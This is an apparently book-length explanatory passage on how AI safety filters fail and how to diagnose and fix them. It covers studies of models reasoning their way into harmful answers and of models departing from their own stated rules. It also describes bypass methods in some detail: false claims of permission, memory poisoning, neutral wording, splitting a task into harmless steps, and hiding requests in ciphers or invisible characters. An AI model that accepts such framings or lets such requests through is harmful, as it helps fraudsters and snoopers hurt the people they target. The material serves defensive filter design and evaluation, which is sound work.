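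*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) found that training on mathematics, science or code data unrelated to safety can produce this behaviour. Before that training, the models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of 313 harmful requests, and afterwards to between 60% and 95%. The trained models could still recognise harm, labelling 95–99% of the same requests unsafe when asked to classify them, but their reasoning had created an exception for it.

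Yong and Bach found a remedy that needs little data, though they retrained only one model. After they included 50 examples of safe reasoning in its training data, it refused more than 95% of the harmful requests in the safety tests.

Mao and colleagues' remedy, Chain-of-Guardrail, targets the point where the reasoning goes wrong. It has three steps:

1. The model answers a harmful request, and a classifier identifies how its reasoning talked itself round.
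2. The model either rewrites the faulty part or adds a self-check after it.
3. The researchers train the model on the result. In the self-check version, they exclude the faulty reasoning from what the model learns to imitate.

On Alibaba's Qwen3-32B model, the rewriting version lowered the average attack success rate across five safety tests from 39.8% to 6.1%. The model's average score on four math, science and coding tests fell from 85.8 to 84.9. SafeKey, an earlier method, lowered the attack success rate to 9.6%, but the average score on the math, science and coding tests fell to 75.0. On the hardest safety test, 17% of attacks still succeeded with Chain-of-Guardrail, down from 80%.

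Both teams studied models that answer users, and the same test would be worth running on filters that reason through a written policy. If the policy allows managers to see a file when they are arranging cover, such a filter might treat a manager who gives no reason as if they were arranging cover. A tester can check for this by sending the request without a stated purpose and reading the filter's explanation.

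### A claim of permission

The employee who says she is standing in for the nurse may be telling the truth. A filter that receives only her message can't verify this, so it must either allow such requests or block them all, including those from genuine stand-ins.

Claims like hers were among the most common methods in the logs that Cisco Talos collected, and claiming to own a system was often enough. One bulk-mail operator wanted to send "account update" messages to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that many of the recipients had never signed up and called the plan close to phishing. When the operator said that the addresses belonged to former users of his own site, the model withdrew its objection and suggested an innocent explanation for why the lists carried other companies' names. He had not offered that explanation, and the data contradicted it. Models in the October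 2025 studies supplied similar excuses for themselves, but here a single unverified claim prompted the excuse.

A user's claim can also carry over into later conversations. One fraudster saved a statement to the assistant's long-term memory that all his targets were approved in advance, so he never had to make the case again. If the office assistant has a memory, an employee could falsely tell it once that she works in occupational health and benefit for months.

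Models sometimes asked for proof. When one user wanted to probe a company's systems, the model asked for a link to the bug bounty programme or a written statement of what the company had authorised. In other conversations, the model resumed helping when the user simply repeated the words "bug bounty". The office filter could check the staff list instead.

### A request that never names the harm

Suppose a manager asks an assistant who might struggle with a heavy month. The request doesn't mention health or files, and he may be thinking of people with young children. But the assistant can search the medical folder, and if it uses what it finds there, it will answer with a list of people who are ill. An input filter has nothing to match against the rule, and an output filter has only names to check.

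In *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (November 2026), Cao, Ding and colleagues tested a filter on requests like this. The filter was an AI model that judged whether to refuse each request before it reached a video generator. On a benchmark where every unsafe request named the harmful content, the filter blocked 366 of 374 unsafe requests (97.9%) and none of 225 ordinary ones. The researchers then wrote 509 requests that never named any harm, and the filter blocked 21.8% of them.

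| Kind of request | Requests | Blocked by the filter | Harmful video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implies something unsafe without naming it | 150 | 37.3% | 30.7% |
| Combines details that are harmless separately | 132 | 8.3% | 16.7% |
| Starts harmlessly and hints at a change | 97 | 17.5% | 9.3% |
| Plainly benign, in a risky field such as boxing | 130 | 20.8% | 23.8% |

Cao and colleagues describe all 509 requests as written with an unsafe intention, but those in the last row are innocent requests in risky fields. Leaving them out hardly changes the overall result, since the filter blocked about 22% of the other 379. The filter blocked the innocent requests about as often as the unsafe ones, so it seems to have reacted more to a request's subject than to what the request was likely to produce.

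An automatic judge rated only 21.2% of the 509 videos harmful. The rate is low mainly because the researchers fixed the requests in advance. They did not edit any after seeing the videos or drop those that produced nothing objectionable. A set of prompts kept because they worked would show a much higher rate. A request that only hints at harm can also result in an ordinary video, as most of these did.

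If a request counts as harmful only when its video is harmful, about 108 of the 509 requests were harmful, and the filter can't have missed more than that. The 78% figure is therefore not the share of harmful requests that the filter missed. The judge was also imperfect. It flagged 2.7% of videos from ordinary requests, and in a check against human reviewers it found about 83% of the harmful segments.

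The boxing requests and others like them produced harmful video 23.8% of the time, although nobody had asked for any. A filter that checks only requests would have to block the whole subject to prevent this.

The filter blocked 64% of the implied requests that opened with a harmless scene, compared with 24% of those that didn't. The harmless opening apparently made this filter more likely to block a request, which a tester might not expect. Other filters may well react differently, so it makes sense to test each framing with and without a harmless opening.

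Attackers deliberately choose neutral words. Talos describes Hephaestus, a toolkit that breaks into computer systems without human help. Its builders wrote its instructions with neutral verbs instead of aggressive ones, and Talos found little or no sign that any model had refused them.

### A task split into harmless steps

Hephaestus relied even more on dividing the work. It had more than a dozen agents with separate roles and 15 numbered playbooks, each for one stage of an attack. No agent had the whole objective, so none received a request that looked like a complete attack. Other hackers in the logs did the same by hand, spreading a project over several sessions and files.

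A manager asks an AI assistant for a colleague's taxi receipts, which he needs to approve her expenses. The next day he asks what is at an address that appears on four of them, and learns that it is a clinic. Then he asks what the clinic treats, which is on its public website. The filter allows all three requests because none of them contains a medical file. It would have blocked him if he had asked what his colleague was being treated for.

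A filter that checks only the opening request of a session can make the same error, because it misses any later change to the request. Cao and colleagues tested this with 360 videos in which the request changed partway through. The video became harmful in 33.8% of cases when the new request was unsafe and in 5.0% when it was benign.

Checking every request would solve the problem in the video study, because the second request there was unsafe by itself, but it would not stop the manager with the taxi receipts. To catch him, the filter would need a record of what he had already learned and a rule that prohibits seeking a colleague's health information, however he pieces it together.

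## Working out why a filter missed a request

When a manager obtains health information that the office filter should have withheld, replacing the classifier won't help if it applied the administrator's rule correctly, as it did with the list of file names. A miss can have four causes, each with its own test and remedy.

| Cause | Test | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The definition does not cover the request | Someone who knows the facts, but not the verdict, applies the rule by hand and also allows the request | Rewrite the rule |
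| The filter did not recognise the content | The filter blocks the same request in plain words | Decode or divide the input before checking it, or train on similar examples |
| The filter recognised the content and still returned "safe" | Its explanation or internal activations identify the harm | Retrain it to act on what it recognises, or move the threshold |
| The text alone cannot settle the matter | An innocent person could send exactly the same words, and should get an answer | Give the filter facts from outside the text, or restrict access |

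It makes sense to run the tests in this order because checking the rule takes a few minutes and requires no access to the filter's workings. Retraining a filter on a rule with a gap only makes it reproduce the gap more reliably. Some misses have two causes, so the administrator should rerun the original request after each fix.

### Checking the definition

If the filter is a policy-conditioned classifier, the administrator can confirm a gap in the policy by adding a sentence that covers the request to a copy of the policy and running the request again. If the filter now blocks it, the old wording caused the miss. The section "Writing a definition of harm that covers the outcome" explains how to word the permanent fix.

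A fixed-category classifier may have a gap because its developer wrote the categories for a different job. In *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026), Llama Guard 3 flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of the attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection against agents. False alarm rates were about the same in both tests, at 9% and 10%. The paper's explanation is that a list of kinds of harmful content only partly covers violations of an agent's policy.

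If the definition exists only in a model's training, nobody can read it. Mittal (2026), in *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?*, found that the answers models give when asked about their rules are a poor guide to their behaviour. Mittal asked four models about their policies on 45 categories of harm, including whether they made exceptions and whether phrasing mattered. A judge model sorted the answers into types of rule, such as always refusing or refusing unless certain conditions hold. Mittal then tested the models in fresh conversations, collecting 47,496 observations, and calculated how often their behaviour matched their stated rules.

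| Model | Consistency with its stated rules (1 = perfect) | Harmful prompts refused | Refused after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.545 | 67% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.294 | 66% | 14% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.245 | 56% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 94% | 75% |

In most violations, a model answered a request in a category where its stated rule was to refuse every request. The most consistent model, o4-mini, gave no clear rule for 13 of the 45 categories.

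Some of these mismatches are faults in the stated rule rather than the behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 claimed to refuse all religious proselytising and then wrote a post promoting Hinduism, which seems more sensible than refusing. The drop after rewording may also be smaller than it looks. Some of the reworded prompts were in other languages, and the keyword check could have missed refusals in those languages because it counted any substantial reply without one of 48 refusal phrases as an answer. Still, an operator should test the rules a model says it follows.

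### Checking whether the filter recognised the content

The administrator tests recognition by rewriting the request in plain words without changing its substance or purpose. If the filter blocks the plain version, the original wording or format hid content that the definition covers, as happened with the hateful texts that Chu and colleagues placed among news passages.

A filter can also fail to connect an action with the words of the rule. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (2025) examined 1,091 errors by a classifier that checks an agent's actions on websites against written policies, and found that 90.3% were misses. In a sample of 100 errors, common mistakes included confusing a click on a text box with typing in it, and overlooking that the agent had skipped a final confirmation. The office filter would make a similar mistake if it didn't treat using a tool called "preview"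 as displaying a file's text. The section "Building a classifier that follows the definition" covers training examples that address this.

### Checking whether the filter recognised the harm and allowed it anyway

If a filter explains its decisions, the explanation may show where it went wrong. *ConsisGuard* uses the term "under-enforcement" for cases where the written reasoning identifies a violation but the final decision is still "safe".

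Many filters return only a verdict. For these, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, looked for the harmful meaning in the filter's activations, the numbers a neural network computes as it processes text. If the activations contain that meaning, training can change how the filter uses it to reach a verdict. Otherwise, training on more verdicts won't help, because the filter has no information about the harm to use.

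They used a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) describes the usual method: a researcher picks one layer of the network, records its activations for each input, and trains a linear classifier to predict some property of the input from them. For harmfulness, *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) gives the formula

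probability of harm = σ(u · x + c)

where x is the list of activations, u gives each activation a weight, c is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Because the probe only computes a weighted sum, it can miss information that the network stores in a more complicated form.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama Guard 3 and another open filter, WildGuard, in three steps:

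1. They trained a probe to distinguish 100 harmful prompts from 100 harmless ones on the same topics, all in plain text.
2. They encoded the prompts in 19 ways, including ciphers and invisible characters, and applied the probe without retraining it. A retrained probe might have learned some unrelated difference between the two encoded sets.
3. They read the filter's verdict from the same run. If the probe detected harm and the filter returned "safe", they counted the prompt as read but not blocked.

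The probe appeared to work on 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and 12 for WildGuard under an ordinary significance test, but most of these results were spurious. The general-purpose models underlying the two filters couldn't decode 12 and 14 of the encodings, respectively, at all. The harmful prompts were also longer, averaging 86 characters against 74 for the harmless ones, so the probe could partly rely on length. It also recognised individual prompts from its training. Controls for these problems left three encodings for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard, and a further check removed one of WildGuard's.

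The most striking early result was an artefact. On one cipher, the probe appeared to detect harm in 77 of 100 harmful prompts while Llama Guard blocked none, but the underlying model couldn't decode that cipher. A high probe reading with a block rate of zero would therefore be suspect in any repeat of this test.

The finding that held up best concerns harmful prompts with invisible characters between the letters. Llama Guard missed 17 of 100 such prompts, and WildGuard missed 29. Llama Guard read but did not block about 8 per 100, and WildGuard about 7. Zhang and colleagues consider these two figures lower bounds, because a probe tends to undercount on prompts it wasn't trained on.

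The study may overstate how often the filters understood the prompts they missed, because its probe's threshold also counts a quarter of harmless prompts as read. If the filters had understood none of the missed prompts, the probe would still have counted about a quarter of them, or roughly 4 for Llama Guard and 7 for WildGuard. The study is therefore weak evidence that Llama Guard recognised harm and allowed it, and hardly any evidence that WildGuard did. Such a failure is still plausible. According to *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), earlier experiments that altered activations directly showed that chat models encode harmfulness and refusal separately.

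Neither filter blocked more than 2 in 100 harmful prompts in any cipher, but Zhang and colleagues' probe couldn't show whether the filters had read them. A different kind of probe might find something. The researchers also didn't test whether the verdict depends on the information the probe found. To test this, they would need to remove that information from the activations and see whether the verdict changes. The results cover two filters and one set of English prompts.

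The study tested encodings, but harmless-looking framings are harder to probe. In *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), a probe trained without harmless requests on the same topics wrongly flagged 91–100% of such requests. Retraining with them fixed this, but a classifier that read only the text then did equally well. A probe also can't establish who has permission. In an example from *The Entanglement Wall* (2026), one person analyses a malicious program during an authorised investigation and another adapts it for an attack. Their requests may use the same technical vocabulary but need opposite decisions.

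### When two actions look identical

*AgentTrust* distinguishes lexical threats, which contain a telltale string such as a command to erase a disk, from semantic threats, where a harmful action looks like a harmless one. To test whether more rules would catch semantic threats, its developer added a set for cloud services and automated software builds to the existing 170. On 189 actions he hadn't used when writing the rules, accuracy rose from 48% to 56%. The share of dangerous actions the rules missed fell from 52.9% to 33.3%, with no change in false alarms.

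These are the accuracy figures for six of the eight categories, with those of a language model for comparison:

| Category | Original rules | With added rules | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud accounts and secrets (mixed) | 40% | 70% | 100% |
| Outgoing network traffic (semantic) | 52% | 65% | 83% |
| Automated builds (semantic) | 36% | 48% | 96% |
| Databases (semantic) | 29% | 29% | 86% |
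| Monitoring (semantic) | 59% | 59% | 78% |
| Software packages (semantic) | 50% | 50% | 80% |

The paper states that the added rules left every semantic category unchanged, but its table shows improvement in two of the five semantic categories. The flat results are also less conclusive than they look. The new rules targeted cloud services and builds, so the database score may have stayed at 29% partly because few of those rules concerned databases.

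A pattern-matching rule's output depends only on the text of an action, so the same text always gets the same result. An engineer repairing a failing service and a thief may type the same command to fetch a stored password. A rule that blocks the thief also blocks the engineer, and adding more rules of this kind doesn't change that.

But the same is true of a language model that sees only the command. Since Claude Opus 4.8 scored 78–86% in the three flat categories, many of the harmful actions there must have differed visibly from the harmless ones, for instance in where they sent data or how much they copied. A better classifier would help with those.

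An operator can find out why a filter missed a request by giving a careful expert exactly what the filter saw. If the expert judges the request correctly, the filter needs to improve, but if the expert asks who sent it or why, the filter needs more information.

### What a filter without context must get wrong

In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) state this limit as a proposition about agents that harm the organisations using them. They argue that any classifier that sees what an action contains, but not what the organisation owns, whom it trusts or what it has authorised, will miss some harms that depend on those facts. In their example, forwarding an email to an outside address is harmful only if the organisation doesn't trust the recipient.

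They don't give a proof, but a short one needs only three premises:

1. The classifier's verdict depends only on the content of the action.
2. Some action is harmful to one organisation and harmless to another.
3. The classifier allows that action for the organisation it doesn't harm.

The content is the same in both organisations, so the classifier must treat both the same way. It allows the action where it is harmless, so it also allows the action where it is harmful, which is a miss. Zhang and Jiang don't state the third premise, that the classifier allows the harmless action. Without that premise, the classifier could block the action in both organisations, causing a false alarm instead of a miss.

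The number of errors a filter must make depends on how often each case occurs. Suppose 100 managers send the office assistant the same sentence, and 5 of them are snooping. A filter that checks only the sentence can allow all 100 requests, with 5 misses, or block them all, with 95 false alarms. More generally, if a share p of identical requests is harmful, the filter's lowest possible error rate on them is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

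*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes a similar argument about permission. An action is unsafe if it uses more authority than the user granted. The text of the action doesn't show what the user granted, or whether the instruction came from the user or a prompt injection.

Zhang and Jiang's own experiments suggest that missing context explains only some misses. Their filter, which relied heavily on rules about particular tools, caught all 176 harmful scenarios in a benchmark of general crimes but only 4 of 27 attacks in AgentDojo. A general language model given no information about the organisation caught 16 of the 27, so at least 12 of the filter's misses could have been caught without that information. The comparison favours the language model somewhat, because the researchers showed it the attacker's instruction instead of the agent's tool call.

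Adding context also doesn't help unless the filter can use it. In a pilot with 12 tasks, Zhang and Jiang appended the user's goal to the filter's input as plain text, and detection did not improve. They suspect that the filter needs explicit instructions to compare the goal with the action.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) identifies a different limit on filters, which is that harmful content can be disguised. Part of the argument uses Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine for every possible program whether its behaviour has a given property, such as being harmful. The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers.

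They also proved that a filter for answers of limited length must either block every answer or allow every answer if the model can apply any reversible code to its answer and the user may know a code that the filter doesn't. An encoded harmful answer is as harmful as the original to someone who can decode it, and for any innocent-looking answer, some code turns a harmful answer into exactly that text. The filter therefore can't rule out that an innocent-looking answer is a harmful one in code.

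This is a worst case, because attackers usually don't know which texts a filter permits, and models make mistakes with complicated codes. *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), a later version of the paper, acknowledges that the result doesn't apply to filters that check the request and answer together, and that it didn't consider methods that read a model's internal activations.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2026) later proved a limit for input filters too, in *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment*. Under a cryptographic assumption, there are models for which no filter much faster than the model itself can reliably separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof constructs such a model, so it doesn't establish that any particular commercial model has this property.

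Despite these results, a filter can still catch most of the harmful requests that people actually send. Zhang and Jiang's proposition no longer applies once the filter has the relevant facts. An operator can also restrict access, as Glukhov and colleagues recommend. If the office assistant can't open the medical folder on a manager's behalf, it can't disclose the files to him, however he words or encodes his request. The section "Checking answers, conversations and actions" covers both approaches.

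### One miss from start to finish

A manager asks the office's AI assistant to summarize an employee's medical file, saying he is arranging cover for next week. The filter allows the request, and the manager learns that the employee has depression. The employee complains, and the administrator investigates.

She starts with the rule and its exception for managers arranging cover. The rota shows that the employee isn't away next week, so the manager had no cover to arrange. She gives the rule and these facts to the occupational health nurse, who hasn't seen the filter's verdict. He concludes that the assistant should have refused, so the definition seems to cover the request.

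To check whether the filter recognises the content, she deletes the sentence about cover and sends the rest unchanged. The filter blocks the request on the grounds that a summary would disclose the contents of a medical file, so it recognised the content.

Next, she reads the filter's explanation for the original request. It identifies the medical file and then applies the exception for arranging cover. The verdict follows from that reasoning, so this is not under-enforcement. A filter trained to block such requests would also block managers who really are arranging cover.

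The remaining possibility is that the filter couldn't decide correctly from the text alone. The administrator imagines an honest manager sending the same words about an employee who really will be away. The filter would need the rota to tell the two managers apart. But she then realises that even the honest manager shouldn't get the summary. To arrange cover, he needs the dates of the absence and perhaps a list of duties the employee can't perform, but not the diagnosis. The exception is too broad, and the nurse didn't notice because the administrator had only asked him to apply the rule as written.

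She narrows the exception to dates and work restrictions and runs the original request again. The filter now blocks it, as it would if an honest manager had sent it. A snooping manager could still ask for the dates, but an honest manager might send the same words and should get an answer, so she has the assistant check the rota before it replies to those requests.

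## Writing a definition of harm that covers the outcome

The administrator has rewritten her rule several times, each time after finding a gap. She could keep adding a clause for every request that gets through, or she could write one sentence describing what she wants to prevent and have the filter apply it to each request. Legislators face the same choice between precise rules and broad standards, and legal philosophers have a stock example for discussing it.

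### Precise rules and broad standards

In 1958 the philosopher H.L.A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) explains that Hart wanted to separate the core of a rule, where its application is clear, from its uncertain edge, which he called the penumbra. A car is plainly a vehicle, but bicycles, roller skates and toy cars are harder to classify.

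Lon Fuller replied that the words of a rule can't settle even the clear cases without its purpose. Suppose a group of patriots wants to mount a working military truck in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle, but hardly the kind of thing the rule was written to keep out. Schauer thinks a truck on a pedestal is arguably no longer a vehicle, so he prefers Fuller's other example, in which a railway station forbids sleeping to stop homeless people from living there, and a passenger nods off while waiting for a late train. The passenger has broken the rule without doing anything it was meant to prevent.

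Both rules cover too much. A real ban on wheeled devices in American wilderness areas did too. ADA Chronicles describes the disputes that followed between park rangers and people in wheelchairs.

A rule can also cover too little. In 1889, New York's law on wills let anyone named in a will inherit, except in cases of fraud, duress or incapacity. Murder wasn't among the exceptions, so the law, read literally, let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, though the court refused to allow it. The administrator's rule about contents had the same fault because it left out file names.

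More careful drafting helps only up to a point. Schauer credits the philosopher Friedrich Waismann with the idea of "open texture", that even a precise term can become vague in unexpected situations. For example, "opening a file" seems clear until the company adds a tool that previews files without opening them.

The alternative is a standard, such as a law that requires only that motorists drive in a "reasonable" and "prudent" way. It covers every dangerous speed on every road, but drivers have to guess what a police officer will think reasonable.

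The main advantage of precise rules for a filter is consistency. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's public document on how its models should behave contains more than an instruction to "be helpful and safe". Specific guidance makes a model treat similar prompts alike, whereas the bare instruction would leave the model to decide where every boundary lies. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tried two methods from American law for making vague rules more predictable: giving the model principles of interpretation like those judges use, and repeatedly rewriting a rule to remove ambiguities. Both showed some promise. But a filter can be consistently wrong, as the office classifier was when it allowed the list of file names three times.

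Precise rules are also usually faster to apply. Software can check almost instantly whether a tool opened a certain file, but working out what a manager could infer from a calendar requires a slower filter that can reason.

Precise rules do worst against evasion. Attackers search for gaps in a filter, while drivers don't usually search for vehicles that the park rule omits. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reports a study of 1,709 lists of forbidden commands collected from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists were fragile, depending on the kind of bypass. Lists of commands are an extreme case because they match exact text, but any list of forbidden operations has the same weakness to some degree.

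A standard has fewer gaps of this kind, but people can argue about how it applies. In his defence of literal rules, Schauer writes that people sometimes have to live with a bad result so that judges, bureaucrats or police officers can't modify a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know what is best. A filter that applies a standard has that discretion, and it gets most of its facts from the person who wants the answer. The hackers who told AI models that they owned the systems they were attacking exploited this kind of discretion.

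The administrator can reduce both problems by stating the outcome as a standard and adding precise rules for common cases. The standard covers requests she didn't foresee, and the rules leave users less to argue about.

### Drafting the definition

Research offers little help with writing the definition. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on security for AI agents and found that every enforcement mechanism in them assumed an honest policy author and did not address mistakes in the policy. This section draws mostly on the ways the office rule has failed and on what OpenAI has published about its own drafting.

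The administrator starts with the outcome, which is that someone learns about a colleague's health without a right to know. If the definition mentions how the company stores its information, such as in files or folders, it probably describes a proxy for the harm and won't cover the sick-leave calendar.

Next she lists the operations that can lead to that outcome: opening, summarising, translating, listing, counting, ranking and inferring. The definition has to say that these are examples. Otherwise the filter may treat any operation missing from the list as allowed, which would bring back the original problem.

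"Without a right to know" is still vague, and sensible people could disagree about whether a manager has such a right. So she states who may learn what. Wherever possible, she uses facts the filter can check, such as membership of the occupational health team, instead of facts only the user can supply.

Exceptions need the most care, because dishonest users will try to make their requests fit them. For each exception, the person writing the definition should imagine what someone would have to say to misuse it. For example, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids political persuasion aimed at a specific person, and then considers a user who describes himself and asks the model to change his own mind about a candidate. The recommended answer gives only general arguments, even though persuading someone at his own request seems harmless. Otherwise, anyone could get around the rule by pretending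 to be the person they want to manipulate.

Finally, she adds borderline examples on both sides. OpenAI's examples usually show one acceptable and one unacceptable response to a hard prompt near a boundary. OpenAI uses relatively few and avoids complications that would obscure the point. In the office, a manager may ask which days a team member will be away next week, but not why. A technician may ask for the total size of the medical folder, but not the size of each named file. An employee may ask for her own medical file, but not her husband's if he works there too.

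The result might read:

> The assistant must not help anyone learn about a colleague's health unless they have a right to know. This applies to any source of information and any operation, including opening, summarising, translating, listing, counting, ranking and inferring. Occupational health staff may use medical files for their work, and employees may see their own. A manager may learn when a team member will be away and which duties that person cannot perform, but not the reason, and only when the rota shows a need for cover. Nobody else has a right to know.

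OpenAI considers a rule substantial enough if one reader can use it to write an answer to a realistic prompt that another reader recognises as clearly following or breaking the rule. The administrator can test her draft by giving it to two colleagues separately, along with some requests, and rewriting the parts they disagree about. She should also ask whether they are happy with the results, which she never asked the occupational health nurse about the old rule.

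### Three versions on the same ten requests

Comparing the new definition, called the outcome version, with two simpler ones makes it easier to see what it changes. A staff medical file here means a file in the occupational health folder. The contents version forbids disclosing the contents of a staff medical file to anyone outside occupational health. The broad version blocks any request about these files from anyone outside occupational health.

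Suppose the filter applies each version perfectly, can check the staff list and the rota, and sees one request at a time. The first five requests are harmful and the other five are harmless.

| Request | Contents | Broad | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A manager asks for a summary of a colleague's medical file | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked |
| A manager asks for the names and dates of the files in the medical folder | Miss | Blocked | Blocked |
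| A manager asks for the reasons for absence in the sick-leave calendar | Miss | Miss | Blocked |
| A manager asks for a translation of a colleague's hospital letter, which he found on the printer | Miss | Miss | Blocked |
| A manager asks what a clinic treats, having found its address on a colleague's taxi receipts | Miss | Miss | Miss |
| An employee asks to see her own medical file | False alarm | False alarm | Allowed |
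| A manager who needs cover asks which duties a team member cannot perform, which only the medical file records | False alarm | False alarm | Allowed |
| A technician asks how much disk space the medical folder uses | Allowed | False alarm | Allowed |
| A new employee asks who can open her medical file | Allowed | False alarm | Allowed |
| An employee organising a lunch asks which allergies colleagues listed on the sign-up form | Allowed | Allowed | False alarm |
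| **Misses** | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| **False alarms** | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Switching from the contents version to the broad one is not worthwhile here, though it is a natural reaction to a miss. The switch catches one more harmful request but blocks two more harmless ones.

One of the outcome version's two mistakes is that it blocks the lunch organiser. The fault is in the definition, which doesn't allow for people sharing health information on purpose. The administrator could add an exception that lets an event's organiser see what colleagues entered on that event's form. The exception needs these limits because, if it covered any information that colleagues had "already shared", anyone could use it by claiming that a colleague had told them.

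The definition already covers the question about the clinic, so rewording the definition won't help. The filter misses the question because it sees only one request at a time, a limit discussed in "Checking answers, conversations and actions".

These totals don't show how often each version would fail in a real office, because the requests were invented to bring out the differences between the versions. A coin toss would get five right on average, compared with four for the contents version. The totals also assume that each version is applied perfectly, which favors the outcome version because it is the hardest of the three to apply. A real filter would sometimes misjudge whether a set of file names reveals anything about health.

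### Anthropic's four categories of cybersecurity use

In July 2026 Anthropic published a detailed definition of the cybersecurity uses that its classifiers should block on its Claude Fable 5 model. Almost everything in this field is dual use, meaning it can serve both attackers and defenders, so the definition has four categories instead of a single line between harmful and harmless.

| Category | Who benefits | Examples | Intended treatment |
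|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Attackers, far more than defenders | Ransomware, malware development, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Either, depending on who is doing the work and with what authorisation | Penetration testing, exploit development | Block until Anthropic can limit access to known good actors |
| Low-risk dual use | Mostly defenders | Scanning publicly accessible systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction |
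| Benign use | Defenders, with almost no chance of abuse | Debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow |

This is structured much like the administrator's new definition, with a principle about outcomes and, under it, lists of operations that a classifier can learn to recognise. But Anthropic sorts by more than relative benefit. It acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the prohibited techniques, such as evading detection software, and prohibits them anyway because they can do so much harm and are common in real attacks.

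High-risk work raises the same difficulty as the case of the employee who said she was standing in for the nurse. For now, Anthropic blocks such work for professional testers and criminals alike. This removes the advantage of lying about authorisation, but it stops every honest tester too. Anthropic also blocks many low-risk requests as a safety margin, so that fewer high-risk ones get through.

Anthropic wants defenders to be able to scan their own code, so it doesn't try to block all work on finding vulnerabilities. Its definition treats finding a vulnerability as high-risk only if other widely available models couldn't easily find the same one. Otherwise it is low-risk, because an attacker gains little from Fable 5 that he couldn't get elsewhere, and a defender can fix the problem.

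This is a sensible measure of harm, but a filter can't easily apply it. When someone asks Fable 5 to check a program, nobody yet knows whether the program contains an easy vulnerability, a hard one or none. An input filter can only estimate this from clues such as the complexity of the code. An output filter has the model's findings, but still has to estimate whether other models would have found the same thing.

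How much harm a jailbreak enables also changes over time. In a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks, Anthropic illustrates this with the Log4Shell vulnerability. A jailbreak that got a model to discover Log4Shell in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have been serious. Today the same result would not count as harmful, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. Requests can therefore move from high-risk to low-risk without anyone editing the definition, and Anthropic has to keep its classifier's examples up to date as competitors release new models.

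If several companies adopted this test, they could also weaken one another's limits. Once enough widely available models can find a certain kind of vulnerability, other companies have less reason to block their own models from finding it, even if the first companies to allow it made a mistake. Anthropic doesn't discuss this possibility. The test still seems better than ignoring what attackers can already do, but it makes one company's definition of harm depend partly on its competitors' judgement.

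Harmless-looking framings are most likely to work where an allowed category borders on a blocked one. Anthropic's lists have several such borders:

| More permissive side | Stricter side | What separates them |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering malware (benign) | Modifying or improving malware (prohibited) | Whether the user ends up with an explanation or with better malware |
| Debugging (benign) | Debugging malware (prohibited) | What the program does |
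| Scanning publicly accessible systems (low-risk) | Penetration testing (high-risk) | Whether the user tries to get in |
| Finding a vulnerability that other models can find (low-risk) | Finding one that they can't (high-risk) | The abilities of other models |
| Fixing a simple or already identified vulnerability (benign) | Finding a very complex one (high-risk) | How hard the vulnerability is, and whether anyone has found it yet |

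A request to fix unspecified faults in code falls on the last of these borders, because the model has to find the faults before it can repair them. "Responding to a reported bypass, with the 'fix this code' case" describes what happened when researchers made such a request.

The distinction between exploit development (high-risk) and malware development (prohibited) matters less for now because Anthropic intends to block both. It will matter more if the company starts allowing verified professionals to do high-risk work. Phishing that delivers malware is prohibited, but fraud and social engineering without malware are outside the scope of these classifiers. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics and doesn't consider others harmful. If an operator leaves a type of request out of one filter because another is meant to cover it, the operator should check that the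 other filter does.

### The rewritten biology rules

For biology, Anthropic instead started with a definition of harm that was deliberately far too broad. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Opus 5, a model with less biological capability, answered the blocked queries. Anthropic calls this switch a fallback.

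The company then spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules it uses to generate training data. It described benign uses in detail so that the classifier would allow them, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. The new version, announced on 7 August 2026, reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Users should notice this mainly when they ask about symptoms, lab results or coursework. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5.

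This is good evidence that a more detailed definition can spare many people a needless block, but it doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses, because a fallback count includes harmful and harmless requests alike. Suppose the old classifier triggered on 1,000 requests, of which 20 were harmful, and the new one triggers on 150 of the same requests. Those 150 could include all 20 harmful requests or none of them. The reduction is 85% either way, but in the second case the new classifier has missed 20 harmful requests that the old one caught.

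Anthropic checked for this and reports that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it doesn't give a rate. The old classifier blocked nearly everything to do with biology, so it can't have missed many openly biological requests, and the new, narrower one is unlikely to miss fewer. Retraining might have made the classifier better at recognising disguised requests, but the announcement gives no figures for those either.

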